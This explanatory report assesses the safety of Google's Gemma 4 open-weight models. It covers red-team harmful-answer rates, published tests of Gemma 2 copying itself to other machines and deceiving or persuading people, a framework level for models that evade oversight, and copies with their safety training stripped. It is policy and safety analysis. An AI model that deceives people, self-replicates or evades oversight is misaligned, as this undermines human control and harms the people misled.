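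The results support Google's claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. Gemma 4's highest overall rate in any search was 14.8%, while Gemma 3's lowest was 32.9%. But the tested models differ in size as well as generation. Mitra didn't test the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is closest in size to Gemma 4 31B, or the four smaller Gemma 4 models.

Gemma 4's two weak areas, misinformation and copyright, are missing from Google's list of content policies. The model could therefore have improved in every category Google tested, as Google claims, and still be easy to misuse in others. In the technical report, Google treats misinformation as a problem to address through developer education and guidelines.

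The scores for individual categories are uncertain. Gemma 4's copyright rate was 2.8% in two searches and 69.4% in the third. Mitra rechecked 46 "harmful" verdicts with a larger judge model, which confirmed only 34 of them, including six of the nine on misinformation. Three searches per model are too few for any difference between two models to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

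Mitra's first version, from June, gave much higher success rates because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. The November revision, used here, counts only harmful answers.

### Fewer published results on dangerous capabilities

Tests of content policies measure whether a model will give a harmful answer, while tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much it could help a malicious user if it did not refuse. Capability tests matter more for open-weight models because users can change whether the model refuses.

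Google published several such tests in *Gemma 2* (2024), its technical report on that generation. Since then it has published less each time, although the models have become much more capable:

| Published results | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Low | Low | None |
| Hacking challenges | 34 of 76 in an easier set; 1 of 13 and 0 of 13 in two harder sets | None | None |
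| Copying itself to other machines and obtaining resources | 0 of 10 tasks; 22 of 45 intermediate steps | None | None |
| Persuading and deceiving people | Several experiments with human participants | None | None |
| Repeating training text | Rates given | Rates given | None |

The Gemma 2 results were mostly reassuring. The model failed even the easiest self-copying task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. In the persuasion experiments, it got 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, about as many as Google's Gemini models did. But it was much worse than a human at convincing people of false answers to factual questions.

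Google DeepMind justified testing Gemma 3 less by arguing that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. It reserved detailed tests for models that might pose a heightened risk.

Google gives no such explanation for Gemma 4. It says the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, but also that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing". If the evaluations were the same, Google has results on Gemma 4's dangerous capabilities that it hasn't published.

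Google separately claims on its product page that Gemma 4 undergoes the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. Such protocols can stop outsiders from tampering with the weights before release, but they don't affect what the model will tell a user.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.1 is dated 17 April 2026, 15 days after Gemma 4's launch, so version 3.0 was in force when Google released the first four sizes. Only the 12B model came out under version 3.1.

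The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions:

| Risk | What a model at the critical level could do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
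| Harmful manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| AI research | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research | Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 added two "tracked" levels for less severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

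The security levels describe how well a company should protect its weights from theft, and higher numbers mean stronger protection. Publishing the weights gives up that protection. Google acknowledges that a release may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

The framework nevertheless allows Google to openly release a model that has reached a critical level, without the recommended security, if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google must still reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level, and in judging that risk it may consider what other public models can already do. Google's own governance bodies make these decisions, and the framework has no formula for weighing the benefits.

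### Does any assessment cover Gemma 4?

Google doesn't appear to have published an assessment of Gemma 4 under the framework, which doesn't mention Gemma by name. The framework requires a full assessment only for frontier models, whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Gemma 4 31B probably falls outside that definition, because Google already had Gemini 3 Pro. Google may run a lighter check on other models to see whether they need a full assessment, but it hasn't said whether it ran one on Gemma 4. The EU requirement to evaluate systemic risks probably doesn't apply to Gemma 4 either, given the estimates of its training compute.

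The closest published assessment is Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level, but it reached the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set, though it solved none of 13 in a newer one.

Google DeepMind's reasoning for Gemma 3 would make the Gemini 3 Pro test results good evidence about Gemma 4, because if the stronger model can't give enough help to cause severe harm, the weaker one presumably can't either. But Google kept additional safeguards around Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution against cyber and weapons risks, and it can't monitor how people use a downloaded Gemma or check their accounts. Outsiders can also fine-tune Gemma for a particular harmful task, and tests of an unmodified Gemini don't show how well that would work.

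### Control after release

The framework lists safeguards that Google can use to prevent misuse, including safety training, monitoring and account moderation. Most of them need a service that Google runs:

| Safeguard | Gemini on Google's servers | Downloaded Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Google can update it | Included in instruction-tuned versions, but later changes can weaken it |
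| Filters on prompts and answers | Google runs them | Only if the developer adds them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Google can look for suspicious patterns | Google can't see prompts or answers |
| Identity checks and account bans | Google can block a user | No account is needed to run a copy |
| Repairs to newly found weaknesses | Google can change the model for everyone | Google can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
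| Withdrawal | Google can switch the model off | Google can't recall copies |

Google DeepMind called weight releases "irreversible" in its Gemma 3 report. In its Gemma 4 report, it promises to monitor "downstream model usage", but it can do so only where that use is visible, such as on public download pages. Companies that host Gemma 4 can monitor their own customers and close accounts.

Altered versions of Gemma 4 that no longer refuse harmful requests appeared soon after its release, according to a Financial Times article from May, republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google replied that this was a known challenge for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own before launch.

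Developers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that derived models don't automatically keep the original's safety properties. It proposes a checklist for developers to record whether they repeated the safety tests after each change and compared the results with the original model's. An insurance software firm that fine-tunes 31B, for example, shouldn't rely on Google's tests for its own version.

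Removing dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because a model can't reproduce information it wasn't trained on. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this approach could also leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. Google says it filtered unsafe content from Gemma 4's training data, but doesn't say whether that included technical material on weapons.

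### What the old use policy could enforce

Google also dropped its prohibited-use policy with Gemma 4, but this did little to reduce its power over determined criminals. Google could enforce the policy only if it knew who was breaking it, and an anonymous person running the model on an offline computer could ignore its demands.

The policy forbade people to bypass the safety filters, but The Irish Times reported that altered versions of Gemma 3 existed too. Google wrote in its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports that nobody had yet reported malicious use to it, so until at least March 2025 it had no known cases of malicious use to enforce the policy against.

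The use policy for earlier Gemma models had more influence over identifiable companies with legal departments than over criminals, who were already breaking the law. Google could use the policy against a product that was harmful but legal. It can't use Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence to do that, so the switch changed more for lawful businesses than for criminals.

### Added risk compared with other models

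A model can give dangerous answers and still add little risk if people can get the same help elsewhere. Google made this argument for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, writing that each release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger open models were available. Google doesn't repeat the claim in its Gemma 4 report.

The claim is probably still true. When Gemma 4 came out, people could already download much larger models, as well as Qwen3.5-27B, which is similarly capable. Gemma 4 31B is also weak at long, difficult computer tasks, which limits its use for complex cyberattacks.

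Meta has published a more direct comparison for one of its models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested that model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to design experiments. The model did no better than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Google could run the same comparison for Gemma 4.

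If every developer uses this approach and each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, every release can look harmless while the overall danger keeps growing. Comparing models with a fixed standard, such as what people can do with a search engine, avoids this problem.

### Added risk compared with web search

Google used that standard for Gemini 3 Pro. Experts worked through weapons scenarios and compared the model's help with what they could find online. They found that the model mainly saved time. Its answers on biological, chemical and radiological weapons lacked the detail an attacker would need, and its answers on nuclear weapons contained little that wasn't already on the web. Google cautions that such tests are an uncertain guide to real harm, partly because laboratory work depends on practical skill.

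*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a 2026 pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight and four closed models. About a third of the answers gave real help with weapons or attacks beyond what an ordinary search would return. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond public information in at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

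The two findings are compatible because a model counted among the 15 after a single bad answer, while Google judged whether Gemini 3 Pro would increase the expected harm on a severe scale. The pilot also included explosives, which can kill people without reaching that scale. Neither study settles the question for Gemma 4, since Google tested a different model and Gemma isn't among the models the article names.

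In the pilot, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so open weights didn't by themselves make a model less safe. But two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. A low violation rate for the original Gemma 4 is therefore not evidence of how an altered copy would behave.

*Guardrails Under Test* recommends that before developers publish a model's weights, they test how well its refusals withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, but it doesn't oppose open models. Google hasn't published such a test for Gemma 4.

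### Benefits for safety research

Researchers with the weights can study the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a feature for online scams, which responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince".

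Google's *Gemma Scope* page offers these tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, so researchers can investigate problems such as invented facts and failures to refuse. This is Google's latest set, and it doesn't cover Gemma 4. But the Gemma 4 weights are public, so outsiders can build their own tools. By May, the research group Decode Research had released sparse autoencoders for E4B, which anyone can explore in Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026).

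Public tools also let researchers check one another's methods. AI systems often write the labels describing each feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether such labels still fit when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B and Google's tools, then repeated the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and one of Meta's. Such checks matter for safety because a monitor that relied on a "scam" feature might miss a scam in another language.

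Mitra's study depended on open weights too. Mitra ran all four generations on the same hardware with the same settings, and others can repeat the tests on exactly the same models. The provider of a closed service can change or retire a model before anyone checks the results.

### Privacy and independence

Open weights also let people keep their data private and rely less on one company, as Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in 2025 showed.

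Google can't see what people do with Gemma 4 when they run it on their own hardware. This keeps a hospital's records private, but it also hides someone planning a fraud, and Google can't limit that privacy to people it trusts. A company that hosts Gemma 4 for others can keep some oversight by monitoring its service, but its customers then have to trust it with their data.
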